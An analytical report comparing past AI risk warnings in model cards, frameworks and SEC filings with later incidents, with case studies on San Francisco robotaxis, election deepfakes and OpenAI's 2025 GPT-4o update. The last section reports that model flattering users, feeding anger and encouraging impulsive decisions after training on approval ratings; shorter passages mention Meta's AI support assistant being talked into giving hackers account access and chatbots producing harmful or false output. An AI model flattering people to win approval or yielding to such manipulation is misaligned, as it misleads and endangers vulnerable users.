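Rao and colleagues suspect that developers who adapt an existing model often keep its original risk section, which they may agree with or may never have read. Counting every copy would therefore give a lot of influence to the developers of a few popular models. If one developer wrote two warnings about bias and 3,000 others copied them, those two warnings would make up 16% of all mentions.

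Rao and colleagues say they counted the copies because the same harm can also appear in several news reports. But the AIID groups reports about the same event into one incident, and the researchers counted the 869 incidents, not the 4,406 reports behind them.

It isn't clear how much the copying affected the results. Rao and colleagues report the same shares for this comparison as for their catalogue of 2,863 risks, from which they had removed duplicates. Either the copies happen to have the same mix of risks as the originals, or the comparison didn't include them. In both cases, the developers' column is probably a fair summary of the risks developers write about, but it is poor evidence of what the typical developer on Hugging Face worries about, because the typical developer didn't write about risks at all.

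Later studies also found gaps in the documentation. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covered about 98,000 Hugging Face models. About 17% had an entry for technical limitations and 10% had one for a safety risk assessment. None had an entry for ethical considerations or intended use, probably because of how the researchers extracted the data. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) sampled 100 model cards and found that over 90% described the model's architecture, while roughly 60% listed uses for which the model was unsuitable. That 60% is much higher than one would expect from Rao and colleagues' data, so the results evidently depend on which cards are sampled.

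Many of the original warnings are too vague to check. Developers warned that a model "makes mistakes" or "generates confusion", which no later event could disprove. The developer of one text-to-video model listed the risk that it "outputs realistic faces", which could count as a correct prediction of deepfake fraud or as no prediction at all. Other warnings were more specific, for example that a model performs worse on a particular dialect or can't handle texts longer than 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). These are easy to test, but few journalists would report such a failure, so incidents in the AIID would rarely confirm them.

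### Is there a blind spot for malicious use?

The gap between 4% and 22% for developers is too large to dismiss, and Gao and colleagues also concluded that developers pay too little attention to misuse. Part of the gap may arise because model cards are mainly meant to help honest users, who may heed a warning that a model is unreliable for medical advice. A warning about fraud is unlikely to deter a fraudster. The mix of models also matters, since about 62% of the models on Hugging Face are language models, while many of the malicious incidents involve fake images, video or voices. Developers of models that accept several types of input mentioned malicious use more often. The share of developers' warnings that concerned malicious use also rose about fourfold between 2022 and 2024, so the gap may be closing.

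For the framework authors, the gap is only five percentage points, 17% against 22%. If both sets were random samples, the plausible range for the gap would be about 1 to 9 points. They aren't, and the two percentages measure different things. A framework lists kinds of risk and may give a common harm and a rare one a single line each, so a domain's share depends largely on how finely the authors divided the subject. If all 43 frameworks had listed fraud once, it would make up 43 of the 967 risks, or 4.4%. Fraud and targeted manipulation made up 15% of incidents in the AIID, but the difference between 4.4% and 15% would not mean that the authors had overlooked fraud.

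The gap is much larger for recent incidents. Malicious actors were behind 57% of the 2025 incidents in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's count, 40 points more than their share of the frameworks. All 43 frameworks date from before 2025, so this comparison is at least between warnings and incidents that came later.

### Is the worry about socioeconomic harm foresight?

Socioeconomic and environmental harm received 18% of the attention in risk frameworks but made up 4% of incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID). Rao and colleagues regard the difference as foresight, because such harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace. They may be right, but the data can't confirm it. The AIID's definition of an incident excludes most slow harms, so their share would stay low even if AI were making people poorer.

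Rao and colleagues call it foresight when a harm has more weight in the frameworks than in the incidents, and a blind spot when it has less. Under that interpretation, no result could have counted as a false alarm. Testing the frameworks' warnings about jobs or energy use would require comparing them with employment statistics or electricity consumption, and estimating what would have happened without AI.

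### Company filings before and after an incident

American securities filings contain warnings with clearer dates. Companies that sell shares to the public must file an annual report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its "risk factors" section must describe material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. According to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), large companies devote an average of 13 pages to risk, and false or incomplete statements can lead to fines, lawsuits or criminal charges.

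Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, used these filings for the largest comparison so far of earlier warnings with later harms. They combined the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, then removed duplicates and reports without actual harm, leaving 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed a system involved in an incident.

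Language models then assigned each incident one of the 24 risk types in the MIT repository and used the same types to label passages in the filings that mentioned AI. On samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, the models' agreement with a human coder was about 0.9 out of 1. For each incident, the researchers checked whether the company had named that type of risk in the filings in force at the time, and whether it did so in its next filing.

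This stage excluded most incidents, because 6,771 involved no company that files with the SEC and another 329 were missing filings from before or after the incident. The remaining 1,901 incidents fall into four groups.

| Outcome | Named before? | Named after? | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) | Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors of "harmful content". |
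| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) | Snapchat's chatbot posted a strange image by itself. Two months later, Snap warned that its AI products might fail to perform as intended. |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) | Meta's advertising systems kept collecting data from minors. Its next annual report no longer contained the relevant privacy passage. |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) | A robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. |

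Only warnings made before an incident count as predictions. Companies had named the type of risk beforehand in 852 cases (845 + 7), or 45%. Allmendinger and colleagues also emphasise that half of the incidents belong to a type the company never disclosed. That figure makes the companies look slightly better because it counts risks they added afterwards as disclosed.

Even the 45% may be a little high. The researchers didn't know when the harm began in 865 incidents, so they used the date a database recorded it. Where they knew both dates, the record typically came about four months after the harm began, so some warnings counted as earlier may have come after the harm started. Coverage was about 42% among incidents with a known starting date.

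### Which harms companies named

Coverage varied widely with the kind of harm. Allmendinger and colleagues grouped some of the 24 types into system failures and what they call social system harms. System failures include unreliable systems, false output and security flaws. Social system harms consist of damage to the information environment, disinformation and surveillance, and the concentration of power. These harms are systemic, meaning they affect society or its institutions as a whole.

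| | Incidents | Named before | Named by the next filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 796 | 62% | 67% |
| Systemic harms | 169 | 1% | 2% |
| All 1,901 incidents | 1,901 | 45% | 50% |

None of the 65 incidents that damaged the information environment matched a warning made before or after the incident. In one of them, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Fraud fell in between, with 42% of incidents Missed. But the study provides little evidence about misuse, which developers and researchers supposedly overlook. Malicious actors account for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of those that could be matched to filings. Their incidents often couldn't be matched because no record named the company whose system the criminals had used.

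A few companies account for most of the successful warnings. Tesla had named the type of risk involved in 93% of its incidents, Alphabet in 44%, Meta in 41%, and Amazon in only 8 of 150. Between 2016 and 2019, every system failure that any company disclosed involved Tesla, which had warned about its driver-assistance features since February 2016. By 2021 Tesla was telling investors that its cars had been in fatal accidents and that it expected more. This warning was correct and useful, but it took little foresight because such accidents had already happened.

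Many of the other matches rest on very general language. Two language models reread a sample of 94 Covered incidents alongside the company's earlier warnings. One model classified 46 of the warnings, and the other 51, as describing the harm for the same kind of system or use. Most of the rest were general statements. Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed", for example, counted as a match for long conversations in which its Bing chatbot made things up. If the sample is representative, companies had given a specific warning before only 22% to 24% of the 1,901 incidents.

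### Why companies appear to be improving

The share of Missed incidents fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Coverage in the strict sense also rose, from 28% of incidents before 2023 to 57% since. The number of Missed incidents hardly changed, at about 25 to 35 per quarter, while the number of incidents of types that companies disclosed grew from about 20 per quarter in 2021 to about 70 in early 2026.

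The timing suggests that companies were following public discussion of AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The share of the companies that named any AI harm in their filings rose from 13% at the end of that year to 57% by the third quarter of 2026. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 times that a company began disclosing a new type of risk. Of these, 94% came in 2023 or later, and more than a quarter came in the first three months of 2024. Only 6% followed an incident of the same type at the same company in the previous year, so companies were rarely reacting to their own failures.

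Longer lists of risks would have raised coverage by themselves. The study can't correct for this by measuring precision, the share of warnings that were followed by an incident, because it starts from incidents and doesn't count the other warnings.

Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that companies' warnings about cyberattacks were at first associated with later breaches. After the SEC issued guidance on the subject in 2011, companies began to include such warnings whether or not they were especially exposed, and the association weakened. Warnings about AI may have become less predictive in the same way since 2023.

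### What the shuffling test can show

The difference between system failures and systemic harms could reflect which companies had which incidents, and when. If systemic harms mostly happened at companies that disclosed little, or in years when nobody disclosed much, they would seem neglected even if companies treated all harms alike.

To check this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year and repeated the matching, 1,000 times. In an invented example, a company has six system failures and four systemic harms in a year. Its filing names the risk types of five of the failures and none of the systemic harms, so coverage is 83% for failures and 0% for systemic harms. Shuffling reassigns the ten risk types to the ten incidents at random. Five of the types still match the filing, but they can now fall on either kind of incident, so coverage averages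 50% in each group, as expected if the kind of harm made no difference.

| | Observed coverage | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 62% | 54% |
| Systemic harms | 1% | 29% |
| All incidents | 45% | 45% |

Shuffling leaves a gap of 25 points between the two groups (54 − 29), which reflects differences between companies and years. The observed gap is 61 points, so the other 36 must be related to the kind of harm. Within the 13 companies that had both kinds of incident, the gap was still 52 points. Alphabet, for example, had named 66% of its system failures beforehand and none of its systemic harms.

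In the bottom row of the table, the real filings and random shuffling both give 45% because of the method, so the match doesn't show that companies did no better than chance at foreseeing their own incidents. Shuffling can't alter a company's total unless the company changes its filing during the year, just as five cards out of ten match in the example however one deals them. To test whether companies foresee their own incidents, one could swap the filings between companies, for instance by checking Meta's incidents against Microsoft's warnings from the same year. If Microsoft's list did as well as Meta's own, Meta's warnings would reflect no particular knowledge of Meta.

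### The effect of broader categories

Allmendinger and colleagues repeated the comparison with broader categories, and their results show how much the choice of categories can inflate coverage in real data. They first counted an incident as disclosed if the company had named anything in the same domain, out of 7, and then if it had named any AI harm at all.

| A match requires the same | All incidents Missed | System failures Missed | Systemic harms Missed |
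|---|---|---|---|
| Type (24) | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| Domain (7) | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

The last row gives a minimum. In 26% of cases, the company involved had named no AI harm before or after the incident. These cases make up about half of the Missed incidents. In the other half, the company had warned about AI but not about the type of harm that occurred.

Allmendinger and colleagues say that their finding holds with broader categories. That is fair for the overall share of Missed incidents, which falls by only eight points when they switch to domains. The gap between the two kinds of harm is much more sensitive, shrinking from 65 points to 25 with domains, and to 13 if a warning about any AI harm counts. At the level of domains, a company that warned of inaccurate chatbot answers is counted as having foreseen damage to the whole information environment, because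 both belong to the misinformation domain. The researchers are right to reject that match, but the 98% does depend on how the repository's categories are defined.

The result also depends on how the language models classify vague sentences. In its report of January 2024, Alphabet told investors that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society". The models labelled this as a possible harm to society but did not assign it to any of the 24 types of risk. Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" is no more specific, but they classified it as a warning about unreliable systems. The 24 types include an obvious category for general statements about failure but no obvious one for general statements about society.

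The researchers also considered only passages that mention AI or an AI technique, so they would have missed a social media company's warning about election interference if it didn't use such a term. Companies may therefore have said somewhat more about systemic harms than the 2% suggests, but the study would have to have missed a great many passages for the true figure to be near 67%.

### What silence in a filing means

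A more serious objection is that companies write the filings for investors, and the law requires them to disclose only risks that may matter to investors. A customer injured by a faulty product can sue, but if a search engine's ranking weakens a country's independent press, no single reader has an obvious claim against the company. Executives may have foreseen the harm to the press and left it out because it was unlikely to cost the company anything.

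Several of the results fit this explanation. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents in the system safety domain, the company named only itself as the victim in its warnings. Fraud also fits, because a scam advertisement on a social network hurts the person who falls for it, but American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. Amazon is so large that an accident in one warehouse may not be material to its shareholders, which could explain why its filings so rarely matched its incidents.

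Allmendinger and colleagues accept the point, and don't claim that companies failed to foresee anything or broke the law. They conclude that filings record the risks companies face, not the harms other people suffer. They would like public authorities to fine companies for such harms, which would make the harms material. They couldn't test the financial explanation directly because they had no data on what each incident cost. The low figure for systemic harms could mean that companies foresaw these harms and kept quiet, or that they never thought of them. Companies' internal risk assessments could show which is true, but outsiders rarely see those without a lawsuit or an official inquiry.

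A warning in a filing doesn't prove that the company foresaw the harm. Lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of, because investors may sue over one the company failed to mention and adding a sentence takes little effort. Financial incentives can therefore lead companies to include too many risks that could end up in court while leaving out harms to the public.

Prevented harm can lower coverage as well as precision. Suppose that companies face 200 equally serious risks, name 100 of them in their filings, and that each risk has a 20% chance of leading to an incident. About 20 incidents then come from the named risks and 20 from the unnamed ones, so coverage is 50%. If naming a risk makes managers watch it more closely and halves that chance, only 10 incidents come from the named risks, and coverage drops to 33%. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to disclose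 their safety records in financial filings, according to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. There is no such evidence for AI so far. The AI improvements that Allmendinger and colleagues describe, such as the safeguards Snap added to its chatbot, followed pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

### What companies say once the harm has happened

Companies almost never report in their filings which of their warnings have come true, though the filings would be more useful if they did. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) took 307 incidents from the AIID that involved 21 American companies and searched the companies' filings from the 12 months after each incident. They had fixed their main analyses in advance.

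| Closest mention in the next 12 months | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 (1.3%) |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 (1.0%) |
| General language about the same technology or kind of harm | 278 (90.6%) |
| Nothing related | 22 (7.2%) |

Most of the few incidents that companies mentioned had cost them a lot of money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for winding down a business that used an algorithm to help buy and sell homes. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its robotaxi company, after a crash in 2023. No company mentioned any of the sample's 57 incidents in which generative AI made errors, or any of the 70 that involved misinformation or other harmful content.

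The general language matched both the technology and the kind of harm in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of the two in the other 194. For example, a company whose chatbot produced defamatory statements might have warned about chatbots but not about defamation. Chincholikar and Chawla didn't check whether the general language came before the incident, so these matches aren't evidence that companies predicted the harms.

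The count of four is fairly reliable. The researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the other incidents and found no missed mentions. The legal consequences category is less reliable, because a second coder disagreed about all three cases. Seven incidents are far too few to show whether companies are more open about severe harms. Companies mentioned 2 of the 42 severe incidents and 4 of the 215 limited ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

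Allmendinger and colleagues obtained a similar result with a larger sample. Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). After Covered incidents, they left the relevant warning unchanged in 45% of cases and made only unrelated edits in another 44%. A researcher who used filings as a record of harm would therefore miss almost all of the incidents and mistake most of the companies' correct warnings for false alarms.

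When companies do edit their warnings, the changes can be subtle. In January 2026 Meta told investors that its AI projects "may introduce" new risks and vulnerabilities. On April 17 hackers began talking Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access to other people's Instagram accounts. Thirteen days later, in its next filing, Meta changed the wording to "have introduced".

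## Three releases where warnings were on record

One has to follow a single release from the warning to the outcome to learn whether anyone in a position to act read the warning, or why they went ahead anyway, because comparing thousands of filings with thousands of incidents can't show either. The records are good enough to do this for driverless taxis in San Francisco, for AI-generated media in recent elections, and for a 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

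### Blocked streets and fire engines

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether its operator may charge passengers. In December 2022, General Motors' subsidiary Cruise and Google's sister company Waymo asked the commission to let them sell driverless rides all over San Francisco at any hour. Cruise could already charge for rides, but only in 30 cars, at night and outside downtown.

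The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) and two other city bodies objected in January 2023. SFMTA's *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023) describes 92 reported incidents between late May and December 2022 in which a driverless car, usually one of Cruise's, stopped unexpectedly in a traffic lane. On Mission Street, five Cruise cars stopped together and delayed a bus by at least 13 minutes. In April 2022 a Cruise car obstructed a fire department vehicle on its way to a serious fire, and in June another drove over a hose firefighters were using. The agencies asked the commission to keep new paid services out of downtown and the rush hour at first, to let fleets grow in steps of 100, 200 and 400 cars, and to make the companies report unplanned stops.

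This was only partly a forecast, because such obstructions had already begun by January, and the agencies wrote that "no one anticipated" them before the cars arrived. The agencies expected the disruption to spread if the commission approved both requests, and they suspected that Waymo might be drawing few complaints only because its cars drove fewer miles. Waymo then expanded its driverless service. The monthly counts of reported incidents in SFMTA's *San Francisco’s Comments on the Draft Resolution* (2023), filed on May 31, fit that suspicion.

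| 2023 | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 19 | 19 | 59 | 57 |
| Waymo | 5 | 10 | 34 | 30 |

The counts don't show whether either company's cars were stopping more often per mile. The city had no mileage figures for March or April, and publicity may have made people more willing to complain.

Emergency workers were also writing to the commission by then. In June, the San Francisco Deputy Sheriffs' Association warned in *Waymo and Cruise Robotaxis with Emergency Services* (2023) that the cars were interfering with fire and police work. On August 7, the fire chief and other officials presented the City & County of San Francisco's *Safety Issues Regarding Driverless AV Interactions with First Responders* (2023) to the commission. The fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference so far that year, and the officials concluded that driverless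 cars were "not ready to scale".

The commission approved both requests three days later by three votes to one. In CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), which covers Cruise, it agreed that unplanned stops and encounters with fire crews were hazardous. But its rules required only a complete and reasonable passenger safety plan, not a standard of driving performance. It considered driving ability the DMV's responsibility. It called the city's reports "anecdotes" that were not robust enough to change its conclusions, and said it would collect better data through a separate process.

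So the commission recognized the kind of harm the city had described but considered it less serious than the city did. The city's evidence was indeed patchy, mainly because the commission had never required companies to report unplanned stops, as the agencies had pointed out in January.

The vote may have changed less than both sides implied. Waymo and Cruise could already offer free driverless rides throughout the city at any hour, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). Later incidents therefore can't simply be blamed on the approval.

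### The crash that the city's filings didn't describe

A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, injuring the car's passenger. The DMV asked the company to scale back. On the evening of October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of another Cruise car. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the safety engineer Philip Koopman reconstructs what happened next.

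The car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again and dragged her underneath it for 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and was pulling the car over out of the traffic to make the scene safer. Remote assistance staff connected to the car when it was already moving. One of the car's cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

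The city's main filings list hazards such as sudden stops, near misses, cars entering fire scenes and a high rate of injury crashes, but not a car driving off with somebody trapped beneath it. Cruise's staff evidently hadn't planned for this collision either. According to the investigation Cruise commissioned, they called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

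The warnings count as correct if the prediction is "a robotaxi injures a pedestrian", but not if it has to include the dragging. An engineer couldn't have worked out what to fix from the broader prediction. Koopman argues that designers didn't need to imagine this exact sequence of events. They could have required the car to wait for a person to check the scene after hitting anything that might be a pedestrian. That rule would have covered this case and many other collisions that nobody had thought of.

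Koopman also suggests that the earlier complaints may have made this failure more likely. The press and the city had criticised Cruise for months over cars that stopped and blocked traffic, which would have given its engineers a reason to make cars clear the road quickly. He is guessing at their motives and offers no direct evidence. If he is right, a sound warning about one harm helped cause another. A study that scores each worry separately would count one harm as predicted and the other as missed, without showing the connection between them.

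The limits the city requested might not have prevented the crash, because they applied to paid service. This car had no passengers, and Cruise could have kept sending out cars without charging. Koopman thinks a safety driver could have prevented the dragging, and he considers the many incidents with emergency crews ample warning that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too soon. If he is right, the city's reports were useful evidence that the technology was immature, even though they described different failures.

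The city's objection in January that Cruise withheld basic data on how its cars performed also turned out to be relevant. Fortune (2024) reported that after the crash, Cruise's early communications with some regulators left out the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise acknowledges that the department cited this omission as one reason.

### Were the cars more dangerous than human drivers?

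The May filing also contained an estimate of how often Cruise's cars were involved in crashes that hurt someone. Between June and November 2022 there were four such crashes in 789,976 miles:

4 / 789,976 × 100 million = 506 injury crashes per 100 million miles

The national average was 80 injuries per 100 million miles, so the city put Cruise's rate at 6.3 times the average. The commission replied that the distance driven was far too short, that the average covers every kind of road, and that in three of the four crashes another road user had hit the Cruise car from behind. A safety driver was present in three of the four, and in one of those the driver had already taken over.

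At the national rate, about 0.6 injuries would be expected over that distance, and four or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so small numbers alone don't explain the result. The bigger problem is that the national rate is based on crashes reported to the police, and by Cruise's account, nobody called the police after two of the four crashes. Without those two, the total falls to two, and two or more would occur by chance about 13% of the time. The city's figure was therefore weak evidence that Cruise's cars were unusually dangerous.

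But the commission had even less evidence for its own conclusion that Cruise had "a good safety record". It based this on five collisions without injuries, and the city pointed out that Cruise had reported only 87,283 miles under the permit in question. That is roughly one collision every 17,500 miles.

Better evidence now exists for Waymo, though it comes from the company. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026), a summary of a CNN investigation, reports that Waymo's data show its cars to be significantly less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. If so, people who feared that robotaxis would injure more people than human drivers do were wrong about Waymo. Settling the question takes a crash rate rather than a single terrible crash, because any large fleet will eventually hit somebody.

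The worry about blocked streets has held up much better. The same investigation found that Waymo's cars were still disrupting emergency responses. In July 2026, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reported that the city's first responders were complaining of blocked routes and that a city supervisor wanted to fine the companies. That month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) described proposed national standards to keep robotaxis out of first responders' way. By September, the problem had also come before the San Diego City Council, according to *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (Trevellyan, 2026).

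Two more breakdowns in 2026 show how much the result depends on who does the scoring. After the fireworks on July 4, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic in San Francisco's Presidio district. Some ran out of power and needed towing, though nobody reported an injury (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*). The mayor then asked the state for stricter rules during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*). In November, Waymo paused its service in the city after several cars caused jams on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

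The slides from August 2023 had listed special events and storm damage among the situations that driverless cars handled badly. A generous scorer could count these as two predictions that the city made about three years in advance. But the slide was about cars failing to follow directions from traffic officers, not about flat batteries or deep water, so a stricter scorer might count neither.

The city was right about the kind of harm in its main worry, and it spoke up while there were still few enough cars to address the problem. It is harder to say whether the city judged the seriousness of that harm correctly. Its officials stressed that a fire can double in size in a minute, but they counted obstructions, not people harmed by late help, so some of the reports may describe hazards that never led to an injury.

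### Deepfakes in the elections of 2024

Before the 2024 elections, by contrast, the warnings were general and widespread. That January, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk and said AI was amplifying the risk. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* quotes her and reports that 40% of European voters feared the misuse of AI during elections.

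Other experts were more careful about the size of the effect. In August 2024 the computer scientist Hany Farid wrote that AI-generated misinformation would "definitely" affect the American presidential election, but that nobody knew how much (Farid and McIsaac (2024), in *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*). He was honest about the uncertainty, but his prediction is practically impossible to disprove, because one voter who changed her mind after seeing a fake video would confirm it.

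Some of what people feared did happen. Up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received automated calls that used a copy of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting. Donald Trump circulated an AI-generated image of Taylor Swift endorsing him, and she publicly corrected it. But the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had changed election results, according to Tech Policy Press.

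The most detailed count afterwards is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They examined every case in WIRED magazine's collection of AI uses in elections around the world in 2024. For each one, they identified what the AI was used for and estimated what similar content would have cost without it. Half of the uses weren't deceptive, and the deceptive content would have been cheap to produce without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore conclude that AI made little difference and that the demand for misinformation matters more than the supply.

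The cost estimate is useful because a fake video can count as an AI incident even if a person with ordinary editing software would have made much the same thing. Most comparisons of worries with incidents leave this step out. But even if fakes were already cheap to make, AI could still increase their number. A political campaign could easily afford a convincing fake at $200, but if AI cut the cost to $2, the same budget would buy 100 times as many. Kapoor and Narayanan would presumably reply that there is no demand for that many.

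Their review has other limits. WIRED could collect only cases that somebody had noticed, so it may have missed the most successful deceptions. Kapoor and Narayanan were also assessing their own forecast, since they had predicted before the elections that AI would not cause a misinformation disaster.

The finding that AI didn't change any election results also needs care, because polls can miss small effects. An opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points. If fake videos had moved half a percent of voters in a close race, polls before and after would not have detected it. The evidence is good enough to reject the comparison with an atomic bomb, which implies an effect large enough for polls to detect.

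### Then came the midterms

Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 American midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 election cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. The 2024 total was therefore at most about $62,000, so almost any serious use of the technology in 2026 would have produced a very large multiple.

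The spending came quickly and late. Franz and Ridout (2026) reported in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* that researchers had traced about $80 million to almost 170 ads at the beginning of October. Ten days later, the Wesleyan Media Project, which monitors political advertising, had found 220 ads and at least $137 million in spending, an average of more than $600,000 per ad, according to Greenwood (2026) in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. These were mostly commercials that political groups had paid a lot of money to show, rather than anonymous fakes passed around online.

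Spending measures exposure, and the total includes ads in which AI made only a part, such as the background, as well as ads that show politicians in places they have never been. Republican groups used AI to make opponents appear next to divisive Democrats such as Hillary Clinton, according to The New York Times, as quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) found that more than 70% of the AI campaign videos did not disclose that they used AI. None of these figures show how many viewers believed something false or voted differently because of the ads.

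Lawmakers may have prevented some of the harm in 2024. By that year's election, 20 American states had laws on AI-generated election misinformation, 15 of them passed that year, according to the R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process*. Most of these laws require a label, and only California, Minnesota and Texas had banned such content outright. A judge put one of California's new laws on hold.

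Prevention by law is probably not the main explanation, though. The WIRED collection covered elections around the world, and American state laws had no force abroad. Almost all of the laws protected candidates but didn't cover deception about the voting process, which was the purpose of the New Hampshire calls. And if labelling laws had restrained campaigns in 2024, we would expect more labels in 2026. Franz and Ridout blame the missing labels on the patchwork of state rules, which leaves many ads uncovered. A better test would compare states that passed a law with similar states that didn't, before and after the law passed. Public awareness may also have helped in 2024, but its effect is even harder to measure.

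The evidence on AI use fits "early" better than "wrong" or "prevented". The warnings named the right kind of content about two years before it reached mainstream campaigning. They were wrong about how severe the harm would be in 2024, and their predictions of severity remain untested for 2026. Anyone who scored the warnings in December 2024 would have recorded a false alarm, while anyone who scored them now on use alone would record a hit. A warning about "the 2024 election" had a deadline, which it missed. Without a deadline, its supporters could have kept waiting indefinitely for it to come true.

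### The ChatGPT update that felt slightly off

In the third case the warning was private and so vague that it hardly counted as one. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was too agreeable. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. A week later OpenAI published an unusually frank account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

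Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests of the model's abilities and manner, check for dangerous uses, and give the new version to a small group of users to compare it with the old one (an A/B test). Experienced employees also talk to the model to see how it comes across, in what the company calls "vibe checks". This time, some of those testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some worried about a change in tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy.

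The automated tests looked fine, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI weighed these results against a few people's unease and released the update. It later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this helped make the model more agreeable, because people tend to reward agreement. The A/B test also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, so a model trained to win approval would score better on it. The favourable results therefore weren't independent evidence against the testers' concerns. The automated tests couldn't show whether the testers were right either, because OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy.

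People outside the company drew slightly different lessons. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the A/B test overrule the vibe checks. The newsletter Interconnects was more sympathetic, pointing out that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to look at before a release, that models often seem strange during development, and that it feels risky to rely on an impression nobody can explain.

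OpenAI staff also disagreed somewhat about the cause. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, one of the company's model designers said the update had launched with a system message (standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) that had unintended effects. OpenAI's head of model behaviour said the company had not been careful enough in how it used the feedback. These explanations could both be true, but if staff couldn't agree on the cause afterwards, a tester would have found it hard to name in advance.

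OpenAI noticed within days, by Sunday, April 27, that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system message to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. A few days of ordinary use had revealed a problem that weeks of testing might have missed, but had also exposed the public to it.

### After the withdrawal

Restoring the old version did not end the problems for vulnerable users. *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, an article by someone who then built his own sycophancy tests, describes ChatGPT encouraging grand delusions and self-harm. The OpenAI tests that Mengesha and colleagues used suggest that ChatGPT kept mishandling many difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm until July, months after the withdrawal.

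These tests measured how the model handled a crisis, not how much it flattered people, so they don't show that sycophancy caused the bad responses. But they suggest that the April update was an extreme version of a wider weakness. Nobody can say how many people the update harmed during the few days it was live, because the people affected also talked to ChatGPT before and after.

OpenAI admitted that it had not made deeply personal conversations a main focus of its safety work. People were asking ChatGPT for personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. The testers were judging whether the model seemed helpful and respectful, and may have had no reason to picture a user in the middle of a breakdown. Their warnings came before the release and were right about the general direction of the problem, but they gave little idea of the kind of harm and none of its severity.

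### Not voiced, or not acted on

Incident databases record a harm the same way whether nobody warned of it or nobody acted on the warnings, but the two cases need different remedies. Cruise could not have learned from the city's filings that it needed to stop its cars from driving off after a collision. Finding that hazard would have taken a more thorough search. The fire department's reports, by contrast, were specific and repeated, and the commission agreed with much of their content, but the city lacked a rule that made performance on the road a condition of approval.

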